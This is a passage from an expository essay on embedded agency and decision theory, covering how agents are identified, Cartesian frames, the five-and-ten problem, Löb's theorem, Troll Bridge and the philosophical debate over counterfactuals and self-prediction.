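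No number of trials with one turn each can decide between these models, although examining Emmy's hands might. One response is to do without unobservable counterfactual quantities. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes a decision-theoretic approach to causality that uses only relations among decisions, observations and consequences. Emmy loses little by this before she acts, because the interventional probabilities are enough for choosing a turn, though they still include probabilities for what would follow from the turn she doesn't make.

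### Finding agents by experiment

So far we have assumed that A is the robot's action. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) aims to identify by experiment which variables are decisions. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

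To make this precise, they give every ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

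0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose that we now change a mechanism, either by putting the cheese mostly on the left or by making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. A mouse that knows about the change will choose left. It could find out through repeated trials under the new conditions, whereas a change to one trial after it has settled on a policy comes too late for it to adapt.

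The procedure for finding agents has three steps:

1. Take any two variables, which may be mechanisms, and hold all the others fixed by intervention. Change one of the pair and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other's probabilities change.
2. Look at each arrow from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V. Label it "terminal" if V's mechanism still responds when nothing depends on W any more, but stops responding when nothing depends on V.
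3. Classify V as a decision and W as a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake.

In the example, the mouse responds to the cheese's location even though nothing further depends on the cheese, and it stops responding if its choices no longer affect where it goes. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's decision rule is therefore terminal. The mouse also responds to the ice, but only as long as the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position is only a means of getting the cheese.

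Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct picture under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism, and another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. The procedure can fail when an assumption doesn't hold. For example, it classifies a human and a robot assistant as a single agent when they have the same utility.

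Under this definition, the left-turning robot isn't an agent, because it never adapts. The note-reading robot isn't one either, because it always responds to the notes by the same rule. If a device in the floor exchanged the notes whenever the robot started to turn, turning away from the $10 would be better, but the robot would still turn towards it and get $5. The planning robot, which simulates the room before it moves, would adapt if someone added the device to its simulation.

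Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats in the same way. If the heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The paper also applies this to reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally is not.

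### Choices as rows, environments as columns

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from a division between agent and environment, rather than trying to detect agents, and studies how one division relates to another. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an option and an environment. A finite frame can be written as a table. Garrabrant's original post on the subject, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, has an example with an umbrella.

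| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | umbrella in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| Carry none | no umbrella in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

The agent can ensure a fact if the fact holds in every world in some row, and can prevent it if the fact fails in every world in some row. The agent controls a fact if it can both ensure and prevent it. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains. If we add a column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls anything, because every row now contains a world with no agent.

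What an agent can observe also depends on the table's rows. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one when the fact holds and the other when it doesn't. In the table above, the agent can't observe the weather. If it could look outside first, the table would have two more rows, one for carrying an umbrella only in rain and one for carrying it only in sun.

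Garrabrant proves that no agent can observe a fact it controls, as long as there is at least one column. If an agent could observe whether it was carrying an umbrella, it would have the option "carry one if I'm carrying none, and none if I'm carrying one". No row can satisfy this contradictory condition.

In the robots' room, an agent that can look at the notes has four rows: always left, always right, towards the $10 and towards the $5. The left-turning robot follows "always left" and the note-reading robot follows "towards the $10". A table of only what one of these robots actually does would have one row. By the definitions, an agent with one row controls nothing and can observe everything, because with only one option it trivially has every conditional option. Whoever draws up the table supplies the alternatives by adding rows that the robot won't follow. Garrabrant says that he takes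 the agent's ability to choose freely as basic.

In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah gives a deliberately unnatural example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. The table is well formed, and the atmosphere can ensure that the world is no colder than a middling temperature. Nothing in the mathematics rules out treating the atmosphere as an agent.

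The mathematics is useful for moving the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose a team has two members with two options each, in an environment with two possible states. If the whole team is the agent, the table has four rows and two columns. If only one member is the agent, the other is part of the environment, so the table has two rows and four columns, with the same eight outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues call that member a subagent of the team. An agent that commits to never using some of its options also becomes a subagent of its earlier self, because its table keeps the same columns but loses some rows.

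### Optimising distant things

John Wentworth asks which of the many influences that cross a boundary should count as actions. Suppose we draw a causal graph of the world and cut it in two, with the agent on one side. Arrows into the agent's side are observations, and arrows out of it are actions. But a person's hair constantly bumps into air molecules, and each collision would count as an action. The cut can also move, since drivers often identify with the whole car. And we could draw a boundary around a rock and claim that it optimises its "actions" for the goal of doing whatever it does.

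Wentworth's answer is to count only the optimisation of things far away in the causal graph, with many layers of variables in between, as when someone plans a party weeks ahead. He argues that distant parts of a graph affect each other only through a fairly small summary, which is the information that survives through all the layers. For example, a gas affects distant things mainly through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, and hardly at all through the path of any one molecule. He defines actions as the contents of the outgoing summary and observations as the contents of the incoming one.

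The vibrations of the robot's motor and the warmth of its circuits are soon lost in the surroundings, but which note it took still matters if the owner spends the money a month later. Drawing the boundary at the robot's wheels or at the door of the room makes little difference to this summary of what the robot did. The exact position of the boundary therefore matters less, as long as we don't move it to a quite different part of the world.

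Wentworth considers an objection to his own idea. If an agent wants to maximise a utility u that depends on some distant outcome X, we can define a new utility on its actions,

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)],

which is the expected value of u when we set the action to A. The $9 and $6 in the earlier table are an example. Any optimisation of distant things is therefore also an optimisation of nearby things. He replies that the reverse needn't hold. Almost any system optimises something nearby, so that condition alone tells us little. He had not yet shown that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't.

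Readers raised further difficulties. A virus is tiny but can have large and distant effects, so even a very small interaction may belong in the summary. One reader pointed out that a bacterium following a chemical gradient seems to pursue something right next to it. Wentworth answered that it is optimising its own future state, which is far away in time. The same reader imagined a rock connected to a person who presses buttons according to the rock's internal state, and asked where the optimiser's boundary would then lie. Wentworth granted that his proposal wasn't meant to settle this, and that it left out robustness to changes in the environment.

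### Does the world supply the boundary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a frame, a set of prior commitments that they consider arbitrary. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They then argue that each of these conditions requires a choice:

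- **Boundary.** A person using a stick may or may not include the stick. In a learning program, the boundary could take in the whole neural network or just its last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on which we choose.
- **Source of action.** Whether an action starts inside a system depends on which causal variables we include in the model.
- **Goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
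- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule from inputs to outputs adapts, if any change of output counts. It doesn't adapt, if we count only changes to the rule itself.

Whether the note-reading robot passes Kenton and colleagues' test depends on which variables the model includes. With N included, it failed because its rule stayed the same when the device swapped the notes. If a modeller leaves N out and includes only the turn and the money, swapping the notes changes how the turn affects the money, and the robot responds by turning the other way. It then passes the test, as long as we change the payoffs only in ways that its camera can see. The left-turning robot fails with either set of variables.

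Kenton and colleagues themselves point out that which variables count as the decision and the utility depends on which variables the model includes. In their example, a blueprint leads to a thermometer, which gives a correct or incorrect reading. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and the correct reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the utility if we leave out the reading. Each description makes sense, because someone chose the blueprint to get a thermometer that works.

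Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. The argument seems to establish that a judgement of agency needs a frame, but that doesn't make every frame equally good. We need a reference point to say how fast a train is moving, but once we have chosen one, the train's speed is a fact we can measure. Similarly, once we have chosen the variables and a way of setting them, we can find out by experiment whether the mouse changes its rule when the ice gets more slippery.

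Some candidate boundaries are matters of fact about the world. One that Abel and colleagues mention is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the values of these variables, learning more about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. But a stone's surface might have this property too, so a Markov blanket could mark out an object without showing that the object is an agent.

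Kenton and colleagues' experiments may offer a better clue. Most physical mechanisms don't depend on one another. Countries differ in altitude, but altitude affects air temperature in the same way everywhere. A decision rule, however, changes when the mechanisms that link actions to results change. Such a dependence in a model is evidence that the system contains an agent, but it doesn't always show where the agent begins and ends. In one of their examples, a learning system has an "actor" that chooses and a "critic" that predicts rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, and a coarser but still accurate model contains one.

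Usefulness could also help us choose between frames. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us explain and predict it. By this standard, the atmosphere is a poor candidate for an agent, because talking about its choices adds nothing to what a meteorologist can already predict. Abel and colleagues think Dennett's standard could become a formal principle for selecting frames, but they leave open which principles are defensible.

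### An action made of the robot's own parts

The equation for M gives an amount of money for each turn, including the one the robot doesn't make. This is the function f from actions to values that Demski and Garrabrant found missing from Emmy's world, and it is available here because the model's author wrote it down. An engineer can test the equation by turning the robot by hand in many similar rooms. With only one room and one run, the engineer has to work out the value for the other turn from general knowledge of money and robots.

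To intervene, we must also be able to set the action separately from the other variables. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one excludes a value of another. N, A and M meet this condition, but adding a complete physical description of the room as another variable would violate it, because the description includes how the robot's parts move, and the robot's turn consists of those movements. We couldn't set A to "right" while the description has the wheels carrying the robot to the left.

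We can avoid the contradiction by describing only the robot's circuits up until it turns. The intervention do(A = right) then gives a strange but consistent story in which the camera reads both notes correctly, the circuits select the left one, and the wheels carry the robot to the right. An observer can accept this because the circuits affect the money only through the turn, so the answer is still $5. But when the robot is reasoning about its own action, its model has to include the circuits it reasons with, and to evaluate do(A = right) it has to suppose that those circuits will have no effect on what it does.

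## How an agent that can predict its own action goes wrong

An agent whose model includes its own circuits may be able to work out what it is going to do. Suppose Emmy examines her own reasoning and becomes certain that she will turn left. Conditioning on a right turn then means dividing by zero, as it did for the note-reading robot:

P(keeps $5 | right) = P(keeps $5 and right) / P(right) = 0/0.

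This has no value, so she can't compare the two turns. Demski and Garrabrant point out that under standard Bayesian theory, any agent that knows its own source code has this problem. The theory gives a probability of 1 to every logical truth, and what a deterministic program returns for a given input is a logical truth. Real agents can work out only some of what follows from what they know, but that may include their own next action.

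### The five-and-ten problem

A conditional such as "if I take the $10, I get $10" involves no division, so an agent could try to prove conditionals instead of calculating probabilities. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can fail. An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about how much money it gets. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent is a program A and its world is a program U. Each can refer to the other's code through quining, a technique that lets a program work with a description of itself.

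```
A():
    search for proofs, up to some limit, of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it receives whichever amount it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. If the search goes on for long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though taking the $10 pays more.

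The reason is partly what "if" means in formal logic, where "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Any conditional whose first half is false is therefore true. If the agent takes the $5, "A() = 10" is false, so "if A() = 10, the agent gets $0" and "if A() = 10, the agent gets $10" are both true.

### How Löb's theorem leads to the $5

The other part of the explanation is a theorem about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. One such system is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for "P is provable". We might expect the system to prove □P → P for every sentence P, because this only asserts that a proof of P can be trusted. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, implies that it can do so only for sentences that it can prove anyway:

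if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system then proves "if L is provable, then P". It also proves that L is provable, since it can check the proof, so it proves P. This shows that if L is provable, then P is provable. We assumed that the system proves □P → P, so it can conclude that if L is provable, then P. That conditional is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

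In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

The agent's failure then follows in seven steps:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds this proof, or some other proof in which x is greater than y. In either case the agent returns 5.
3. The world therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because "A() = 10" is false.
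5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can itself prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

None of these steps contains a logical error, and P is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. They use "spurious counterfactual" for the same problem in agents that don't rely on proofs. Such an agent wrongly evaluates an action as bad, so it never takes that action. The agent in the example can also prove, from the world's code, that taking the $10 pays $10. This doesn't contradict P, because the two conditionals together imply only that the agent doesn't take the $10. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent's refusal of the $10 makes P true.

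The argument depends on how the agent searches. Step 2 requires a limit high enough for the search to reach the proof, and a careful version of the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The program also treats the actions differently, taking the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that accepts any proof about the payoffs of its actions, and then takes the action with the higher payoff according to that proof. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each note pays its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If we replace U with a more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the shortest proof is spurious.

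The agent needs to know what would follow from "A() = 10", which for this program is a logically false statement. Most accounts of counterfactuals cover worlds in which a coin landed the other way, but not worlds in which a program returns something it provably doesn't return. Claims about the second kind of world are called logical counterfactuals, and there is no agreed theory of them.

### A small chance of acting differently

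If an agent is uncertain what it will do, every action has some positive probability, which removes the 0/0. People often say that every agent has this uncertainty, because even one that knows its code perfectly can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the value can then be well defined without being sensible. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still use the usual spurious reasoning within that 95%.

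They illustrate the other difficulty with an agent that nearly always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and in that case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. Suppose that a robot would find $5 on the left and $10 on the right, but that a robot with damaged circuits loses whatever it picks up. If only damaged robots go right, then

P(damaged | right) = 1,

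and the expected payoff of going right is $0. The robot compares this with almost $5 for going left, so it goes left. It makes no difference whether a damaging ray has a chance of one in a hundred or one in a billion, because the calculation conditions on a right turn, however rare that is. The robot avoids the right because only a damaged robot would go there, and only a damaged robot would go there because working robots avoid it. A robot that expected always to go right would make the opposite choice, since for that robot a left turn would be the sign of damage.

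Human decisions rarely go wrong in this way. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes Jack, who can take a bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it. We also don't advise him to take the bus on the grounds that he would have a brain tumour if he hired the limousine. Schwarz observes that we consider the possible results of a choice and ignore its possible causes. An intervention on the robot's turn would also ignore the turn's causes, and would give a payoff of $10 for going right. Similarly, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that the payoff of an untaken action should not be inferred from the supposition that one took it.

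### Taking whatever one proves one won't take

Another repair, known as the chicken rule, aims to stop the agent from proving what it will do. Before anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once.

Suppose an agent with this rule could prove the bad sentence P. It can also prove from the world's code that taking the $10 pays $10. Since the payoff can't be both $0 and $10, it could prove that it doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10. The formal system could verify this by following the program's steps, so it would prove both that the agent takes the $10 and that it doesn't. A consistent system can't do that, so the agent never finds a proof of P. The agent can still prove that each note pays its face value, so it takes the $10.

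There is a probabilistic version of the rule, on which an agent takes any action to which it gives a probability of zero. It prevents the 0/0 in much the same way, since a well-functioning agent then can't be certain that it won't take a given action. (Forced exploration, in which an agent sometimes acts at random, has a similar purpose for agents that learn from experience.)

### The troll under the bridge

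In *Troll Bridge*, Demski uses results by Sam Eisenstat to object to the chicken rule. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent could instead wade through the stream. It gets +10 for crossing safely, 0 for wading and −10 if the troll blows up the bridge.

In the version that uses only logic, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each action would pay, and takes the action with the highest payoff that it can prove. It reasons as follows:

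1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I can prove that wading pays 0, so I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing pays at least 0.
3. I would then have proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and crossing would pay −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10.
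6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing pays −10.

The agent wades through the stream. As far as anyone knows, Peano arithmetic is consistent and the bridge is perfectly safe.

One reply is that the agent is right to be careful. If P in Löb's theorem is an obvious falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. The bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, so an agent that acts only on proof shouldn't cross. A reader of *Troll Bridge* restated the agent's reasoning in a way that sounds quite sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do.

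Demski accepts that this agent shouldn't cross, and that its reasoning is not obviously pathological. But it bothers him that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it arguably ought to be unsure. It reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge. He compares this with choosing a move in chess, where we have to work out a move's consequences before we can call it insane. Suppose a player sees that giving up her queen forces checkmate in four moves. She would be wrong to think, "Only a bad player gives up her queen, and a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so I had better not." A spectator might reasonably draw that conclusion about her, but she can't use it to evaluate the move.

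The reply is much weaker when the agent can take risks. In the probabilistic version, the agent gives a probability of zero to whatever its logic refutes. It follows the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, wading if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of this, crossing would be worth

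0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8,

so it should clearly cross. But suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it rates crossing at −10 and wading at 0, and it would cross only because of the chicken rule. The troll would then blow up the bridge, so crossing would indeed pay −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing pays −10, and the agent wades. It would still wade if the explosion cost it only 0.000001, because it treats the explosion as certain and never weighs the risk.

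A reader objected that the argument for the logical version depends on details of the agent's program, such as what it does by default. Demski answered that we can adjust the troll to match. For example, if the agent crosses when there is a tie, the troll can also blow up the bridge whenever there is a tie. The agent doesn't have to know every logical truth, as long as it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Demski also says, without giving the proof, that an agent learning from experience might cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, then discover the argument and stop.

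He traces the failure to the agent treating a possible action as something it has observed. It adds "I cross" to what it knows and then infers what the world would be like. An agent that conditions on its action does the same, which is why the robot in the cosmic-ray case treats a right turn as evidence of damage.

*Troll Bridge* concludes that agents without the chicken rule are vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common than troll bridges, but that agents with the rule are vulnerable to trolls. A full theory of logical counterfactuals might avoid both problems, but variants of the troll bridge example defeat some of the proposed theories. The example's original purpose was to refute a conjecture of Garrabrant's that used proof length to identify good counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and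 Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where, under the conjecture, the claim that an action would yield 0 counts as a good counterfactual, although its proof uses the inconsistency of the agent's own theory as an intermediate step. Demski allows that the troll may be too hard a test. He doesn't expect many real agents to meet one, but uses the case to check whether a theory of counterfactuals is right.

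### A prize that depends on what the agent expects to do

Löb's theorem is not the only source of trouble. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves an impossibility result for agents that use only conditional probabilities. He separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. A decision X is counterfactually optimal, in his terms, if the beliefs give

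E[R | X] ≥ E[R | Y]

for every alternative Y, where E[R | X] is the expected reward given that the agent decides on X. To avoid 0/0, he assumes that the beliefs give every option a positive probability. He thinks this realistic, because the deciding part might change slightly between the last inspection and the decision.

By the theorem, for any n there is a decision problem with n options in which every such agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a counterfactually bad decision. With ten options, that probability is at least 90%.

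The proof uses n closed boxes and a predictor who knows the agent's data and prior beliefs. The predictor can therefore calculate the probability the agent assigns to choosing each box. At least one box has a probability of 1/n or less, since the probabilities add up to 1. The predictor puts a prize in the first such box and leaves the others empty. Suppose there are four boxes, and the agent expects to choose them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The prize goes into the third box, because it is the first with a probability of at most 0.25. The agent knows how the predictor works, so it knows the prize is there, but it also thinks it has an 80% chance of choosing a different box.

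It seems that the agent could simply take the third box, and nothing in the setup prevents this. But if the agent had foreseen that it would do so, it would have given the third box a higher probability, and the predictor would have put the prize somewhere else. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent must lose. It shows that in some problems an agent can't both predict its own decision well and expect to make the best one. (The result barely changes if the agent is only very confident, rather than certain, that the predictor knows its beliefs.)

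AIXI, the ideal learner that stands outside its environment, escapes the theorem because of an assumption built into its design. The reward that AIXI expects from a decision doesn't depend on how likely AIXI thought it was to make that decision. In symbols,

E[R | X and P(X) = p] = E[R | X and P(X) = q]

for any probabilities p and q. The boxes break this rule, because a box that the agent is likely to choose is empty for that very reason. Hoang argues that an embedded agent can't rely on the rule, since something else in its environment could examine the agent and base the rewards on what it finds. He concludes that counterfactual optimisation isn't a procedure that an agent could follow in every case. It is a property that a good procedure will often have and that no procedure always has.

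### May a deliberating agent bet on itself?

The calculation that gave 0/0 starts from a probability for Emmy's own action. Some philosophers think she shouldn't have one while she is making up her mind. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's own control. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, other people may still assign probabilities to Emmy's choice, and so may Emmy when she isn't deliberating about it.

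*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) includes an argument about bets. Suppose Emmy is choosing between the $10 and the $5, and someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if she takes the $10. If the bet costs 90 cents, she can accept it, take the $10 and make 10 cents on the bet. She can profit in this way at any price below $1, so her fair price for the bet is $1. If fair prices measure probabilities, she must be certain that she will take the $10. But then taking the $5 is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has only one option left. A theory of rational choice is supposed to pick the good options from a larger set, so it would be of no use to her.

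Levi says an agent could have probabilities for its own acts without contradiction, but they would be useless for deliberation. He solves the 0/0 problem by removing the denominator. On his view, an agent should evaluate each option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, and it needs no probability for the option itself. This requires him to reject Jeffrey's theory, which gives probabilities to acts along with everything else.

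Hájek argues the opposite in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. People are uncertain what they will do while they deliberate, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Someone choosing a drink can judge that they are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and much more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. A ban on assigning probabilities to one's own actions would also rule out probabilities for other events. If Hájek is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, then under the ban he can't have a probability for her worrying while he is choosing a destination. An embedded agent would lose many beliefs this way, since its action is closely tied to the state of its own circuits.

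He also rejects several steps in Levi's argument. A rational agent needn't be certain that it will choose rationally. Even if it is, it may still have to work out which option is rational. Being certain that you won't do something doesn't make you unable to do it. A diner who is sure of choosing the red wine could still choose the white. Similarly, an agent may have proved that it will take the $5 even though nothing prevents it from taking the $10.

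Hájek would deal with 0/0 by no longer defining P(B | A) as P(B and A) divided by P(A), a definition he has long argued against. If a proposition G has not been assigned a probability, the ratio is undefined, but the probability of G given G should still be 1. The same objection seems to apply when G has probability zero. If conditional probabilities aren't defined as ratios, Emmy can be certain that she will turn left and still assign a probability to keeping her money given that she turns right.

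In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), Joyce also thinks that agents can predict their own acts while deliberating, though he says causal decision theory doesn't force them to. He objects that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. In Joyce's view, an agent's beliefs about its own decisions help to make themselves true by bringing those decisions about, but they play no part in justifying what it does. The five-and-ten agent shows why this distinction matters, because its proof also makes its own conclusion true, and the agent then treats the proof as a reason for taking the $5.

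Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), agrees with much of Hájek's criticism but argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. Liu and Price defend the thesis by appealing to the "transparency" of first-person reflection, which is roughly the idea that an agent settles what it will do by asking what to do. *Prediction and Decision* likewise holds that deciding, no less than predicting, gives you a view of your own future.

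Levi can avoid dividing by zero by not assigning probabilities to the agent's own acts, and Hájek can avoid it by not defining conditional probability as a ratio. But neither solution determines the value of the action not taken. If Emmy is certain that she will turn left, the rules of probability allow her to believe either that she would keep the $5 if she turned right or that she would lose everything. She could therefore still believe a spurious counterfactual under either solution.

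### Options without causes

Schwarz describes a robot that never has to explain its own choices. It chooses among basic options, X₁, X₂ and so on, which he calls motor commands. Choosing X₂ sends a current down a particular wire from the processor to the wheels or limbs. The commands aren't labelled with the movements they normally produce, such as "raise the left arm", because that design, though the simplest, fails when the robot is standing beside a wall and the arm can only push against it. The robot's database records what is likely to follow from X₂ in various circumstances, which the robot can learn by trying commands and observing the results.

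The database contains nothing about what leads the robot to choose X₂. In the robot's beliefs, X₂ is logically independent of every physical fact, including facts about wires and circuits. The robot therefore can't infer from X₂ that a cosmic ray has struck it, and it is always certain that every command is available. Schwarz thinks humans may work in roughly this way, which would explain why we tend to see our choices as coming from outside the natural order. He calls this picture a useful fiction, since the robot's choices do have causes.

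This design avoids the failures described so far by leaving something out of the robot's model. It works for a robot that doesn't study its own program, but the five-and-ten agent does, and can prove which command the program will issue. To keep the fiction, the agent would have to ignore that proof when it evaluates its options, and Schwarz doesn't say which other conclusions the agent should then ignore. He suspects that the only correct alternative would represent agents as physical systems, and asks how that could work for our own deliberation.

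### Why the answer looks easy from outside

Anyone who reads the two programs in the five-and-ten problem can see that the agent should take the $10. This illustrates Demski and Garrabrant's point about viewing a problem from outside, because readers have already separated the agent from the world. In effect, readers replace U() with a function U(a), where U(5) = 5 and U(10) = 10.

But U() as written has no input. Once A's code is fixed, U() and A() are each a single number. The agent can prove things about these numbers, but "A() = 10" is either true or false, and the agent can't pass 10 to U() to see what it would return. If we gave the agent U(a) instead, it could evaluate both actions and take the better one without proving anything about itself, but someone would first have to construct U(a).

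In this example the construction is easy, because U refers to the agent by name. The world could instead contain the agent's program in a different form, scattered among thousands of lines of code with nothing marking where it begins. The two programs also don't determine which way of separating the agent from the world is correct. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because the confusion remains even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum of money, not because they expect intelligent machines to get stuck when they foresee their own actions.

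Cutting the agent out is harder if U runs the agent's program twice, once to choose a note and once in a machine that predicts the choice. We could put the 10 in place of both runs or only the first, and the best action may differ between the two resulting functions.

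## What else must differ if the action differs

When a reader puts 10 in place of the agent's output, other facts about the world have to change too. Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment in the distant past, and let L be the laws of nature. If the world is deterministic, H and L together imply that Emmy turns left. If she turns right, H or L must be false, so a different action requires a different past or different laws. If the action is a program's output, mathematics would have to be different as well, because what the program returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. A hardware fault could change what a robot does, but not what its program returns. Causal interventions cut the action off from its causes, so they don't determine which of these facts changes.

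Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, turns the physical constraint into a puzzle. Suppose that you didn't blink just now. Three claims seem plausible:

1. If you had blinked, the distant past would have been the same.
2. If you had blinked, the laws of nature would have been the same.
3. Anything that follows from what would have been true if you had blinked would have been true as well.

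In a deterministic world, the past and the laws imply that you didn't blink. The three claims then imply that if you had blinked, you wouldn't have blinked. Dorr doesn't accept this conclusion, because people are good at working out what would happen in simple deterministic systems such as rows of dominoes. He also keeps the third claim, at least for a finite number of facts, so he has to reject one of the first two.

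### Changing the laws with a small miracle

David Lewis gave up the second claim. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. For everyday events, the closest worlds with A match ours exactly until shortly before A. A small miracle (a local exception to the actual laws) then occurs, after which those laws hold again. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed gives the example of Richard Nixon, who doesn't press the button on his washing machine. In the closest worlds where he does, perhaps one extra neuron fires in his brain, he presses the button, and an hour later his clothes are ready.

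For the note-reading robot, the miracle could be a single switch in its circuits flipping the wrong way. The notes would still be where they were, so the robot would have turned right and picked up the $5, as it does under the intervention.

This seems to imply that people can break the laws of nature. In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), Lewis replied by distinguishing a weak ability from a strong one. Suppose the past and the laws determined that he would leave his hand on his desk. He claimed the weak ability, meaning that he could still have raised his hand, and that if he had, there would have been an exception to a law before the hand moved. Raising the hand would not have caused that exception. He denied having the strong ability, which would be to do something that itself broke a law or caused an event that did, such as throwing a stone faster than light.

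Helen Beebee argues in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* that Lewis's view of laws prevents him from ruling out the strong ability. Lewis holds that the laws are the regularities in whichever true description of the world best combines simplicity and strength. Beebee takes this difficulty as a reason to reject this view of laws.

Dorr objects that even a small miracle has strange consequences. In his example, Frank has devoted his career to defending a deterministic law, and the law is true. If any change to the present requires a miracle, then the law would have been false, and Frank's career devoted to a mistake, if someone had put a glass of water on his lectern. Frank could also escape regret over any foolish act by telling himself that if he had acted otherwise, his life's work would have been wrong.

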